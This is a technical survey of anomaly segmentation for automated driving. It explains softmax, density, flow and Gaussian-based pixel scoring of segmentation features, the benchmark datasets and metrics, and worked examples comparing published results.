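# Scoring road anomalies pixel by pixel with Gaussians and normalizing flows fitted to segmentation features

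## The task, the data and the measures

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, car or sky. In automated driving, a neural network does this for each camera frame, and the software that plans the car's path relies on the result. Such a network, a *segmenter*, learns from images that people have labelled with a fixed list of classes. For road scenes, the list usually comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in European cities with 2,975 training images. Its 19 classes, the *known classes*, cover people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, truck, bus, train), built structures (building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign, traffic light), and the ground and surroundings (road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky). An *anomaly* is an object or region that belongs to none of these classes, such as a sheep, a sofa or a lost tyre. Anomaly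 segmentation means finding anomalies pixel by pixel. Each pixel gets an *anomaly score*, which should be high on anomalies and low everywhere else.

### Why an unknown object gets a familiar label

At each pixel the segmenter computes one number per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns the 19 logits into 19 probabilities,

$$\sigma(\mathbf{z})_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

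and the pixel takes the class with the largest one. The probabilities add up to one whatever is in the picture. Nothing in the formula stands for "none of these", so the pixels of a sheep have to go to some class on the list. In *Fishyscapes*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues show a dog that comes out as road, at high confidence. A longer version of the same work, *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), by Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, has a tiger that comes out as a person.

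The simplest anomaly score is one minus the largest softmax probability. It relies on wrong labels having low probabilities. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for 3D anomaly segmentation in driving, gives this formula and the related max-logit score, which is the largest logit with its sign flipped. Suppose there are only three classes, and a patch of ordinary road gets the logits 9, 2 and 1. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 99.9%. If an unfamiliar object gets the lower logits 2, −5 and −6, that probability is still 99.9%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An object can therefore get a high probability for a class it doesn't much resemble. The softmax score is the same in both cases, while the max-logit score rises from −9 for the road to −2 for the object.

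Networks can also have low confidence where there is no anomaly. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) tested two other measures of uncertainty, the spread of a network's predictions under random dropout and the spread across four separately trained copies of a network. The uncertain regions tended not to coincide with the unknown objects.

Blum and colleagues tested softmax confidence on real photographs of small items left on the street. Catching 95% of the anomalous pixels meant also flagging 44.8% of the normal ones. This false-positive rate varies between datasets. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) report 56% for softmax confidence on frames from Lost and Found, a German dataset of road hazards, but only 20% on SOS, another German set of obstacle videos. The max-logit score lowered the rate to 36% on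 Lost and Found and left it about the same on SOS.

### One image, 8,192 feature vectors

The alternative is to look inside the network, before the softmax. The segmenter's layers shrink an image as they process it, and each layer outputs a *feature map*, a coarse grid with a list of numbers, called a *feature vector*, at every location. The *stride* is the number of image pixels between neighbouring locations in each direction. A Cityscapes image is 1,024 pixels high and 2,048 wide, so at stride 16 the grid has 1,024 / 16 = 64 rows and 2,048 / 16 = 128 columns. That gives 8,192 feature vectors for about 2.1 million pixels. Counting from zero, the pixel in row 700 and column 1,000 falls in row 43 and column 62 of the grid.

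Each location covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, although its feature values also depend on the surrounding pixels. A cardboard box 48 pixels wide and 32 high fills six locations if it lines up with the grid. At three times the distance, the same box is 16 by 11 pixels and no longer fills even one. At stride 32, the grid is only 32 by 64, and a small object fills even less of a location.

Density scoring starts by running normal driving images through the network and collecting these feature vectors. By the arithmetic above, the Cityscapes training set should yield about 24 million of them at stride 16; Blum and colleagues report 22 million. The next step is to fit a *density model*, which estimates how probable any given feature vector is on normal images. The model can be as simple as one Gaussian per class, or it can be a normalizing flow, an invertible network that gives exact densities.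 Each of the 8,192 locations in a new image is then scored by its improbability, usually the negative logarithm of the density. This gives a 64 by 128 score map, which is interpolated to 1,024 by 2,048 so that every pixel has a score. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) still follows this outline. It treats every location as an independent sample, takes two feature maps at stride 16 and one at stride 32, and adds up the scores on the stride-16 grid.

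The main attraction of such a model is that it can be fitted without examples of anomalies. However, a feature vector can be improbable without coming from an unknown object. Wet cobbles are road, but a model fitted only to clean asphalt may assign them a very low probability. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem on a test set with many kinds of road surface. A normalizing flow fitted to Cityscapes features had to flag 46% of normal pixels to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, compared with 17% for plain softmax confidence.

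*Outlier exposure* trains the network on images or pasted objects that stand in for anomalies. The stand-ins might be objects cut from a general photo collection, or regions of the training images that fit no class. The network learns to give them a high anomaly score, or to spread its softmax probabilities evenly over them. On one of Chan and colleagues' two test sets, a method of this kind flagged only 15% of normal pixels at the 95% mark, against 72% for softmax confidence on an ordinary segmenter. But retraining can make the network worse at segmentation. When Blum and colleagues added an extra output class for unlabelled regions, the mean overlap between predicted and true classes on Cityscapes dropped from 80.3% to 70.4%. A more serious concern is that the network may learn little beyond how to tell Cityscapes from these particular stand-ins. Delić and colleagues, who propose a competing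 method, argue that the quality and coverage of the stand-ins limit how well such detectors can do.

### The test sets

Nearly all the detectors in this field are trained on Cityscapes and tested on other datasets. These test sets differ so much that a detector's score on one is a poor guide to its score on another. All but the oldest have a *void* label for pixels excluded from scoring. The shares below are fractions of the scored pixels, except for Road Anomaly, where they are fractions of all pixels.

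| Test set | Images | Anomalies | Anomalous share | Pixels that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Pasted animals, furniture, boats and the like | 2.4% | All except void |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | Small real items on the street | 0.3% | All except void |
| Road Anomaly | 60 | Animals, rocks, tyres, construction equipment | About 10% | Apparently all |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | Anything outside the 19 classes, often large | 14% | All except void |
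| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | Toys, sleighs, tree stumps on the road | 0.3% | Road and obstacles only |
| ISSU, static | 980 | Objects on or near Indian roads | 2.4% | Depends on protocol |
| ISSU, temporal | 1,140 | The same kinds, in dashcam video | 1.4% | Depends on protocol |

The two Fishyscapes sets come from Blum and colleagues. For the Static set, they pasted objects from the Pascal VOC photo collection into Cityscapes validation images at random sizes and positions, and added synthetic fog to some of them, so the street scenes are very close to the training data. For the other set, they took real photographs from Lost and Found, relabelled the whole image instead of just the road, and removed sequences in which the "hazard" was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes has classes for both. The camera setup matches that of Cityscapes, but the places are housing estates, industrial areas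 and car parks. The objects are tiny, averaging 0.13% of the image according to Chan and colleagues, which is about 2,700 pixels, or 11 locations at stride 16. Both sets have small public validation sets, of 30 and 100 images, and it matters which set a reported result comes from.

Lis and colleagues collected Road Anomaly from the web. Its pictures show villages and mountain roads as well as streets, in varied weather, and some were taken from beside the road. *ATTA* (2023), a method for adapting detectors to new surroundings at test time, attributes many of earlier methods' false alarms to these differences. Chan and colleagues later extended the set and mention adding a void class, which suggests that the original had none. This is hard to reconcile with a table by Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, which lists 10% of the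 pixels as anomalous and 33% as normal, leaving more than half in neither class.

RoadAnomaly21, the extended version of Road Anomaly, is the first of two tracks in the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. Chan and colleagues cleaned up the older images and added 68 new ones, so results on the two datasets are not independent. Anomalies can be anywhere in the image. Mountains, water and street lights are labelled void because they fit no known class but are not anomalies of interest. The average anomaly covers 4.1% of the image, about thirty times the Lost and Found figure, and the largest covers about 40%. In RoadObstacle21, the second track, obstacles cover 0.1% of the image on average and appear at various distances, some in snow or at night. Only the road area is scored in this track, so errors on buildings and trees don't affect the result. The test labels of both tracks are hidden, and entrants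 submit their predictions to a server.

ISSU, from Laskar and colleagues, is the newest of these sets and the most cluttered. Its anomalies include tyres, bins, water tanks, barricades, animals, traffic cones and deep potholes, on the road or within two metres of it. The scoring excludes anything smaller than 7 by 7 pixels. Unknown objects that are common in Indian traffic, such as auto-rickshaws, are void. Laskar and colleagues score the same images under two protocols. The road-anomaly protocol counts every non-void pixel, while the road-obstacle protocol counts only road and anomaly pixels. ISSU also has its own training set, so one can compare a detector trained on Indian roads with one trained on Cityscapes.

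### Average precision and the false-alarm rate

To turn scores into decisions, pick a threshold and flag every pixel above it. *Precision* is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous. *Recall* is the share of anomalous pixels that get flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. *Average precision*, or AP, is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds:

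$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n,$$

where $P_n$ and $R_n$ are precision and recall at the $n$-th threshold. *FPR95* is the share of normal pixels flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous ones. It is the measure behind the percentages given so far.

In an example with ten pixels sorted by score, the two anomalous ones rank first and fourth. When the threshold passes the first, recall is 1/2 and precision is 1. When it passes the fourth, recall is 1 and precision is 2/4. AP is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, or 75%. Detecting 95% of the anomalous pixels means detecting both, and at that threshold two of the eight normal pixels are also flagged, so FPR95 is 25%.

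AP depends heavily on how rare the anomalies are. For example, a detector might, at some threshold, catch 80% of anomalous pixels and wrongly flag 1% of normal ones. If 14% of a million pixels are anomalous, as in RoadAnomaly21, it flags 112,000 correctly and 8,600 wrongly, a precision of 93%. If 0.3% are anomalous, as in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, it flags 2,400 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so its precision falls to 19% even though both rates are unchanged.

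Assigning random scores to pixels gives a baseline. At any threshold, the flagged pixels contain the same share of anomalies as the whole dataset, so precision is constant and AP equals that share. Blum and colleagues report a random AP of 0.3% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found test set and 2.5% on Fishyscapes Static, which agrees with the pixel counts. Random scoring gives an FPR95 of 95% on every dataset.

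Softmax confidence gets an AP of 1.8% on the Lost and Found test set, which is six times the floor but still very poor. At the threshold that gives its FPR95 of 44.8%, an average image there would have about 760,000 falsely flagged pixels and 4,600 correctly flagged ones. On RoadAnomaly21, Chan and colleagues measured an AP of 28.0% for softmax confidence, but this is only twice that dataset's floor of 14%, and FPR95 is worse, at 72%. AP can differ even between the validation and test halves of one dataset. On the Lost and Found validation images, the same score gets an AP of 5.6%.

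The hardest few objects determine FPR95. Laskar and colleagues tested RbA, a detector built on a segmenter that predicts whole masks, after training it on ISSU's own training set. On the static test images it had an AP of 75.7% and an FPR95 of 73.4%. With outlier exposure, AP rose only slightly, to 79.1%, while FPR95 fell to 3.9%. Pictures in the supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) show what goes wrong when FPR95 is high. RbA misses a few anomalies wholly or in part, and the threshold has to drop so far to catch them that most of the image is flagged.

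## Choosing the features and labelling them

If a network maps a cardboard box and a stretch of road to nearly the same feature vector, a density model will give them nearly the same score, however well it fits the data. The results therefore depend a good deal on which network and layer the features come from. Models that treat each class separately also need a class label for every feature vector, which the image labels don't directly supply.

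When a detector misses an object, it's hard to tell whether the features or the density model is at fault. To investigate, Blum and colleagues projected the feature vectors of individual images onto a plane. The object's vectors formed a separate group in an image where their detector worked, but lay close to the normal vectors in one where it failed. The plots didn't show whether the network had mapped the object onto familiar features or the density model was too inflexible to assign low density to the gaps between normal vectors.

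### Which layer

Blum and colleagues took their features from the segmenter DeepLabv3+. Its encoder shrinks the image, a pooling stage gathers context at several scales, and a decoder recovers some of the lost resolution. Blum and colleagues trained a normalizing flow on each of nine layers. On five layers they also tried a nearest-neighbour score, which rates a location by its similarity to the closest training vectors. The table gives AP in percent on the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

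| Layer of DeepLabv3+ | Flow | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, entry block | 1.27 | – |
| Encoder, middle, unit 4 | 2.14 | – |
| Encoder, middle, unit 6 | 2.38 | – |
| Encoder, middle, unit 8 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| Encoder, middle, unit 10 | 2.52 | – |
| Encoder, middle, unit 12 | 2.22 | – |
| Encoder, exit block | – | 1.80 |
| Multi-scale pooling | Never converged | 2.97 |
| Decoder, first convolution | 0.16 | 3.84 |
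| Decoder, second convolution | 2.77 | 2.46 |

All of these values are very low, and they barely change across the middle of the encoder. Blum and colleagues chose the second decoder convolution for the flow, but it beats the best encoder unit by only a quarter of a point, on 100 images and with one result per layer, so I wouldn't read much into that difference.

The first decoder convolution is the best layer for nearest neighbours but the worst for the flow. The flow's AP on this layer is 0.16%, below the 0.3% that random scores give on the test set.

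Blum and colleagues report that flow training failed to converge on the layers that worked best for the nearest-neighbour method. They suspect that the pooling layer's features have a very peaked distribution and that this made the arithmetic unstable. A flow learns by raising the density at the training vectors, and when these lie in a very thin region, the density there can grow almost without limit.

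The ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, can cause the same trouble. Some features may be negative for every training vector, so after the ReLU they are all exactly zero. Suppose we fit a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ to such a column of zeros. Its log-density at zero is

$$-\ln s - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi,$$

which is 6.0 for $s = 0.001$ and 12.9 for $s = 0.000001$. There is no best value, and training keeps shrinking $s$. The fitted model is then absurdly sensitive. With $s = 0.001$, a test value of 0.01 lies ten standard deviations out and adds 50 to the negative log-density. Blum and colleagues found it critical to take the features before the ReLU, where the negative values still have an ordinary spread.

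Apart from the choice of layer, one can tune the flow's settings on normal images alone, by checking how well it fits vectors held out from training. Layers can't be compared this way because they differ in dimension and spread, which puts their densities on different scales, so a better fit on one layer doesn't mean better detection. Blum and colleagues therefore picked the layer using validation images with labelled anomalies, which qualifies the claim that a density model needs no examples of anomalies.

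In more recent networks, the last layer seems to be a good default. Delić and colleagues fitted flows to two layers of a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each patch using information from all the others. They averaged the results over Road Anomaly and the two Fishyscapes validation sets. Layer 17 gave an AP of 65.1% and an FPR95 of 7.9%, while the final layer, layer 23, gave 77.5% and 3.4%. In a convolutional network, the last stage also had a slightly higher AP than the one before it (68.7% against 66.8%), and adding the scores of several layers did better still.

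### Which network

Extracting the segmenter's own features takes no extra computation, since the network has to run anyway. But it learned them only to tell 19 classes apart. Nothing in that training preserves information that doesn't help with the task, so the features may lack what distinguishes a crate from a wall. Many recent detectors instead use DINOv2 or DINOv3, two families of networks that Meta trained on very large image collections without class labels. These detectors use *frozen features*, meaning the network's weights stay fixed while the density model learns.

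The cleanest comparison comes from Delić and colleagues, who fitted a single flow to the features of each of two versions of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. The version trained to classify the labelled photographs of ImageNet gave an AP of 51.9% and an FPR95 of 17.7%, while the DINOv3 version gave 68.7% and 7.8%. Their largest gap in AP was between Swin-L, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, at 27.6% and a DINOv3 transformer at 77.5%, but those two networks also differ in architecture. Size made little difference, as a smaller DINOv3 ConvNeXt came within half a point of the large one.

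Even the ConvNeXt comparison changes two things, because DINOv3 was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. *FlowCLAS* (Lee, Leveugle and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the training images can matter. Its detector is a flow on frozen features, trained with outlier exposure to push the vectors of pasted objects away from the normal ones. The paper repeats this training with different encoders. All figures are percentages, and "fine-tuned" means further training on Cityscapes labels.

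| Encoder | Lost and Found AP | FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, base size | 15.0 | 39.2 | 72.8 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2, base size | 81.0 | 1.9 | 94.2 | 5.1 |
| DINOv2, base size, fine-tuned | 80.7 | 1.4 | 90.6 | 5.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 85.2 | 0.7 | 92.3 | 4.8 |
| DINOv2, large, fine-tuned | 86.1 | 0.6 | 92.0 | 4.0 |
| Swin-L | 84.5 | 12.2 | 83.6 | 10.8 |
| Swin-L, fine-tuned | 69.5 | 5.6 | 87.0 | 9.6 |

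DINO and DINOv2 both learned without labels and have nearly identical architectures, but AP on Lost and Found is 15.0% with DINO and 81.0% with DINOv2. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since DINO learned from ImageNet and DINOv2 from a much larger collection. The training method changed too, so the data may not explain the whole gap. Training without labels therefore doesn't guarantee good features for this task. Swin-L, which was trained with ImageNet's labels, reaches 84.5%, but the same type of network came last in the comparison by Delić and colleagues, who used no outlier exposure. A flow trained on pasted objects can probably use features that a plain density model cannot.

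The two Swin-L rows are the most direct test of how specialising in the known classes affects a network. Lee and colleagues point to the drop in AP on Lost and Found from 84.5% to 69.5% and warn of overfitting to a narrow set of normal images. But FPR95 on Lost and Found falls by more than half, and both measures improve on Road Anomaly. Fine-tuning DINOv2 changed little, except that the base model lost 3.6 points of AP on Road Anomaly. Lack of training doesn't explain this, since the supplement to *FlowCLAS* gives 40,000 steps with 8 images each, or about 108 passes through the Cityscapes training set. The fine-tuning method, Rein, may have protected the features, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

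These results suggest that features trained only to separate known classes are a riskier starting point, but that training on Cityscapes doesn't consistently make good features worse. Every encoder in both studies was first pretrained on a much broader set of images, so neither study tests a network trained only on the 19 classes.

Good features are also not enough, because the design of the density model evidently matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues took FastFlow, a flow designed for industrial inspection, and fitted it to features from the large fine-tuned DINOv2, without outlier exposure. On Lost and Found, its AP was only 8.9% and its FPR95 was 94.4%. On ALLO, a dataset of synthetic space-station images, replacing FastFlow's standard encoder with the DINOv2 one lowered AP from 29.2% to 13.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the distribution of the richer features is too complex for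 the flow to model. Yet Delić and colleagues got an average AP of 74.3% from DINOv2 features without any stand-in anomalies, using a flow that takes the class into account.

### From pixel labels to patch labels

A flow fitted to all feature vectors together needs no labels, but a model with a separate density for each class needs to know the class of each vector. Assigning that class is awkward because people label pixels, while a feature vector describes a whole patch, which is 256 pixels at stride 16.

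The grid is about the same for the newer transformers. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2024) uses a frozen DINOv2 network that computes 1,024 numbers for every patch of 14 by 14 pixels. According to the longer journal version (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025), the method first resizes the image so that its longer side is 1,792 pixels. A Cityscapes image becomes 896 by 1,792 pixels, which gives the usual grid of 64 by 128. DINOv3 has patches of 16 by 16 pixels, according to *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), so it produces the same grid without resizing.

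In a 16×16-pixel patch at the edge of a road, with columns numbered from 0 to 15, road might fill columns 0 to 7 (128 pixels), a thin pole column 8 (16 pixels), and sidewalk the rest (112 pixels). The network computes one vector, a *blended feature*, from the whole patch. There are three common ways to label this vector.

**Nearest-neighbour resizing** shrinks the label image to the size of the feature grid by keeping one pixel per patch. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) labels features this way before computing a mean and covariance for each class. If the software keeps the pixel in row 8 and column 8, the patch is labelled pole, although the pole covers only 6% of it. If it keeps the top left pixel, the patch is labelled road. In both cases, the blended vector is included in that class's mean and covariance as if the patch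 contained only that class.

**Linking to every class** avoids the arbitrary choice. Blum and colleagues did this for a second nearest-neighbour score, which checks whether a location's neighbours in the training data belong to its predicted class. Our patch would be linked to road, pole and sidewalk, and would match a prediction of any of the three. This score did worse than the version that ignored classes, with an AP of 0.8% compared with 3.5% on the Lost and Found test set, and 15.8% compared with 44.0% on Fishyscapes Static. The labelling rule may not be the only cause, because the two versions used different layers and Blum and colleagues call their implementation naive.

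**The 90% rule** keeps a patch for training only if more than 90% of its pixels, or at least 231 of 256, have the same label. Our patch is therefore discarded, while a neighbouring patch that is all road is kept. Vojíř and colleagues introduced the rule in *PixOOD* after seeing that mixed patches harmed training, and Delić and colleagues adopted it for their flows.

Vojíř and colleagues compared thresholds of 50% and 90% on three datasets, scoring only the road area. At 90%, mean AP rose from 94.22% to 94.80% and mean FPR95 fell from 1.77% to 1.64%. They call the gain modest and defend the rule mainly because it fits a model that assumes one class per vector. They didn't include nearest-neighbour labels in the comparison, and these can be much worse than labels from a 50% majority, as in the pole example.

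The rule also limits the training data for thin objects. A vertical pole 14 pixels wide can fill at most 87.5% of a patch, so it never contributes a training vector to its own class. Whether a pole 15 to 28 pixels wide contributes depends on how it lines up with the grid. A long pole is certain to fill more than 90% of some patch only if it is at least 29 pixels wide. The density for poles is therefore fitted to nearby, thick ones. At test time, though, the detector scores every patch, including blended ones of a kind absent from training, which contributes to false alarms at class boundaries.

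### How many vectors, and how long

The 22 million training vectors from Cityscapes take up 45 gigabytes at 512 four-byte numbers per vector, and 90 gigabytes at the 1,024 numbers of *PixOOD*. A flow can be trained on them in small batches and doesn't use them afterwards. A nearest-neighbour search has to keep them available and run thousands of queries per image, so Blum and colleagues cut the search's training set to 1,000 randomly chosen images.

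Angus and colleagues ran into memory limits when fitting Gaussians. Their segmenter, PSPNet, has 512 channels in its second-to-last layer, and they estimated a separate mean for each class at each position in the image. On a 64 × 128 grid, the means alone would take 19 × 8,192 × 512, or about 80 million, numbers. They added a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the vector at every location by the same 32 × 512 matrix $W$. This reduces the 512 channels to 32 and would bring the count down to 5 million. The mean overlap between predicted and true classes fell only from 67.2% to 67.0%. The method still needed too much memory with DeepLabv3+, which has a much larger encoder.

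The loss for anomaly detection could be greater than the segmentation result suggests. A matrix of this shape sends at least 480 independent directions to zero. If $\mathbf{d}$ is one of them, then

$$W(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}) = W\mathbf{x},$$

so a road vector $\mathbf{x}$ and an object's vector $\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}$ become identical, and no density model can separate them afterwards. Since the layer learns from the segmentation labels, it will tend to keep the directions that separate known classes. Angus and colleagues had no result with all 512 channels to compare against, so the size of this loss is unknown.

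*PixOOD* reduces each feature vector to two numbers per class. The first is the class logit from a small classifier that runs on the same features. The second is the distance from the vector to the nearest of up to 1,000 *prototypes*, representative vectors learned for each class. This distance still depends on all 1,024 dimensions, so a vector that moves far enough in any direction ends up far from every prototype. The method then fits a Gaussian to the pairs of numbers from normal images, which is much easier than estimating a density in 1,024 dimensions.

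Combining the classifier's softmax confidence with the prototype distance works better than using either alone. In the road-only test of Vojíř and colleagues, the confidence alone had a mean AP of 73.9%, the distance alone 81.1%, and the full method 94.8%. Replacing the prototypes with a single mean per class lowered the full method's score to 88.1%. Vojíř and colleagues explain that a car's wheels and windscreen, for example, look so different that one average vector represents neither. With 200 prototypes, the method reached 94.1%. Going from 200 to 1,000 added 0.7 points and, by the timings in the conference version, lengthened training on Cityscapes from 5 hours to 17.

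## Fitting a Gaussian to each class

The simplest density model fits one Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, using only the averages and spreads of the training vectors, without gradient descent. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for networks that classify whole images, and Angus and colleagues applied it to the locations of a segmenter's feature map in 2019.

### From feature vectors to a score

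Suppose every training vector has a class label, assigned by one of the rules described earlier. Let $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_{N_c}$ be the vectors of class $c$, each with $d$ numbers. Their mean and covariance matrix are

$$\boldsymbol\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{j} \mathbf{x}_j, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{j} (\mathbf{x}_j - \boldsymbol\mu_c)(\mathbf{x}_j - \boldsymbol\mu_c)^\top.$$

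The diagonal of $\Sigma_c$ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how pairs of features vary together. For a vector $\mathbf{x}$ from a new image, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to class $c$ is

$$D_c^2(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol\mu_c).$$

This is the distance from the class mean in units of the class's own spread. A deviation counts for little in a direction where the class varies a lot, and for much more in a direction where it hardly varies. The detector computes the distance to all 19 classes and keeps the smallest:

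$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \min_c D_c^2(\mathbf{x}).$$

A vector therefore needs to be close to only one class to count as normal.

In a two-dimensional example, the road class has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 1), so its standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both at Euclidean distance 4 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 16/4 = 4 and 16/1 = 16. For a Gaussian in two dimensions, the share of vectors beyond a squared Mahalanobis distance $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, so 1% of road vectors lie beyond $-2\ln 0.01 = 9.21$. Only the second point exceeds this cut-off. About 13.5% of road vectors are farther from the mean by this measure than the first point, and about 0.03% are farther than the second.

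These numbers grow with the dimension. In 256 dimensions, normal vectors have an average squared distance of 256, and the 1% cut-off is about 312. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so this cut-off may flag far more than 1% of normal locations.

The fitted model is small. With 256 dimensions, the 19 class means contain 19 × 256 = 4,864 numbers. Each covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has 256 × 257 / 2 = 32,896 distinct entries, or 625,024 for all 19 classes. The total is 629,888 numbers, about 2.5 megabytes at four bytes each.

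Inverting $\Sigma_c$ requires the class's vectors to vary in every direction, which takes at least 257 vectors per class and in practice many more. Neighbouring vectors from one image resemble each other, so the raw count overstates the information they carry. For this reason, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, took at most 500 vectors per class from each image. They also regularised the covariance with a factor of 0.0001. Adding such a constant to each variance keeps a direction with almost no spread from dominating the distance.

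### Smallest distance or summed density

The alternative to the smallest distance is to add up the densities of all the classes. Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, do this with a method called Gaussian discriminant analysis. The density of a feature vector is

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma_c|^{1/2}}\; e^{-D_c^2(\mathbf{x})/2},$$

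where $\pi_c$ is the class prior, the share of the training data that belongs to class $c$, and $|\Sigma_c|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume of the cloud. The anomaly score is $-\ln p(\mathbf{x})$. When one class contributes nearly all the density, this is close to

$$\tfrac12 D_c^2(\mathbf{x}) + \tfrac12 \ln|\Sigma_c| - \ln \pi_c + \tfrac d2 \ln 2\pi.$$

The last term is the same for every vector. The summed density therefore differs from the smallest distance by adding a *log-determinant*, which is larger for widely spread classes, and a prior term, which is larger for rare ones. Summing over all 19 classes instead of taking the most probable one matters little, since it changes the score by at most ln 19, or about 2.9.

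The two extra terms can give different scores to vectors that have the same smallest distance. Suppose the road class above has a prior of 0.4, and a pole class has covariance diag(0.25, 0.25) and a prior of 0.01. One vector has a squared distance of 4 from road, another has a squared distance of 4 from pole, and each is far from the other class. The smallest-distance score is 4 for both. The density score is 2 + 0.69 + 0.92 + 1.84 = 5.4 for the road vector and 2 − 1.39 + 4.61 + 1.84 = 7.1 for the pole vector. Compared with road, the pole class's small spread lowers the score by 2.1, but its rarity raises the score by 3.7.

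In 256 dimensions, the log-determinant far outweighs the prior. If one class has twice the spread of another in every direction, its log-determinant term is larger by 256 × ln 2, or 177, while a forty-fold difference in priors adds only 3.7. Within one class, $\tfrac12 D_c^2$ is typically 128 give or take 11, so an ordinary vector of the wider class would score as more anomalous than almost every vector of the compact class. Using the smallest distance as the score has the opposite weakness. Doubling a class's spread divides all squared distances to it by four, so an unknown object can pass as normal if its distance to one very diffuse class is small.

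Neither Angus and colleagues nor Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two scores on the same features. The choice between them matters less if all classes share one covariance matrix, as in the original method for image classification, because the log-determinant is then the same for every class. That version also needs only 37,760 numbers for 19 classes in 256 dimensions, but it assumes that the features of different classes, such as sky and vegetation, vary equally and in the same directions.

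### One mean per class, or one per position

In dashboard camera images, the road is at the bottom, the sky is at the top, and distant cars appear near the horizon, so the features of a class may depend on its position in the image. To account for this, Angus and colleagues estimated a separate mean $\boldsymbol\mu_{c,i}$ for each class $c$ at each grid position $i$. Each class still has a single covariance matrix, computed from the deviations of all its vectors from the means at their own positions. In their initial tests, this worked better than using either a single mean per class or a separate covariance at each position. They give no figures for these comparisons.

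Mukhoti and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion and used one mean and one covariance per class for the whole image. They measured the distances between class means at three pairs of widely separated pixels in Pascal VOC, a collection of general photographs labelled with 20 object classes and a background class. Across each pair, means of the same class were much closer together than means of different classes. They consider this natural because the network's final layer converts features to class logits with the same weights everywhere in the image.

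The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Pascal VOC photographs come from many cameras and viewpoints, so a pixel's position carries little information about what a class will look like there. In Cityscapes the camera is mounted on a car and the layout hardly changes. *Semi-orthogonal Embedding for Efficient Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation* (2021) fits a separate Gaussian at every position and notes that the features at one position are more likely to form a single cloud if the images are aligned beforehand. Cityscapes images are already roughly aligned, unlike those in Pascal VOC.

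The two groups also measured different things. Angus and colleagues compared how well the designs detect anomalies, while Mukhoti and colleagues compared ordinary distances between means, which ignore the spread within a class. Two road means might be 1 unit apart while the means of other classes are 10 units away. If road features have a standard deviation of only 0.3 along the line between the two road means, those means are still more than three standard deviations apart, and a single mean would blur a real difference.

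Suppose a one-dimensional road feature averages 0 near the car and 3 near the horizon, with a standard deviation of 1 at each position and equally many vectors from both. A single Gaussian fitted to all the vectors has mean 1.5 and variance 1 + 1.5² = 3.25. A vector near the car with the value 3 then has a squared distance of 9 under the position-specific model but only 0.7 under the single Gaussian. The larger distance helps detect the vector if it comes from an obstacle, but it causes a false alarm if the car has just driven onto a slope and the horizon has moved.

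Using a separate mean at each position also leaves very little data for each one. A class that covers 0.1% of the grid locations appears at any given position in only about 3 of the 2,975 training images, and at some positions it may not appear at all. The error in a mean estimated from $n$ vectors multiplies the expected squared distance of a normal vector, $d$, by $1 + 1/n$. With the 32 dimensions that Angus and colleagues used and $n = 3$, this raises it from 32 to 43. A covariance estimated from 3 vectors is worse still, because it has no spread in at least 30 of the 32 directions and cannot be inverted. This may be why the design with a covariance at every position did poorly in their tests.

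Position might help with common classes such as road and sky when the camera is fixed to one vehicle, but the single mean seems safer for a detector that has to work on other cameras.

### Classes with several appearances

A class may also form several clouds for reasons other than position. Buildings, for example, may be brick or glass. A single Gaussian fitted to such a class has to be wide enough to cover all the clouds, so it also covers the empty space between them.

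Suppose that in one dimension half of the car vectors lie around −5 and half around +5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1 + 25 = 26. A typical car vector at 5 has a squared distance of 25/26, or about 1. An unknown object at 0, where there are no cars, has a squared distance of 0 and counts as the most normal vector possible. Any threshold that flags the unknown object therefore also flags typical cars.

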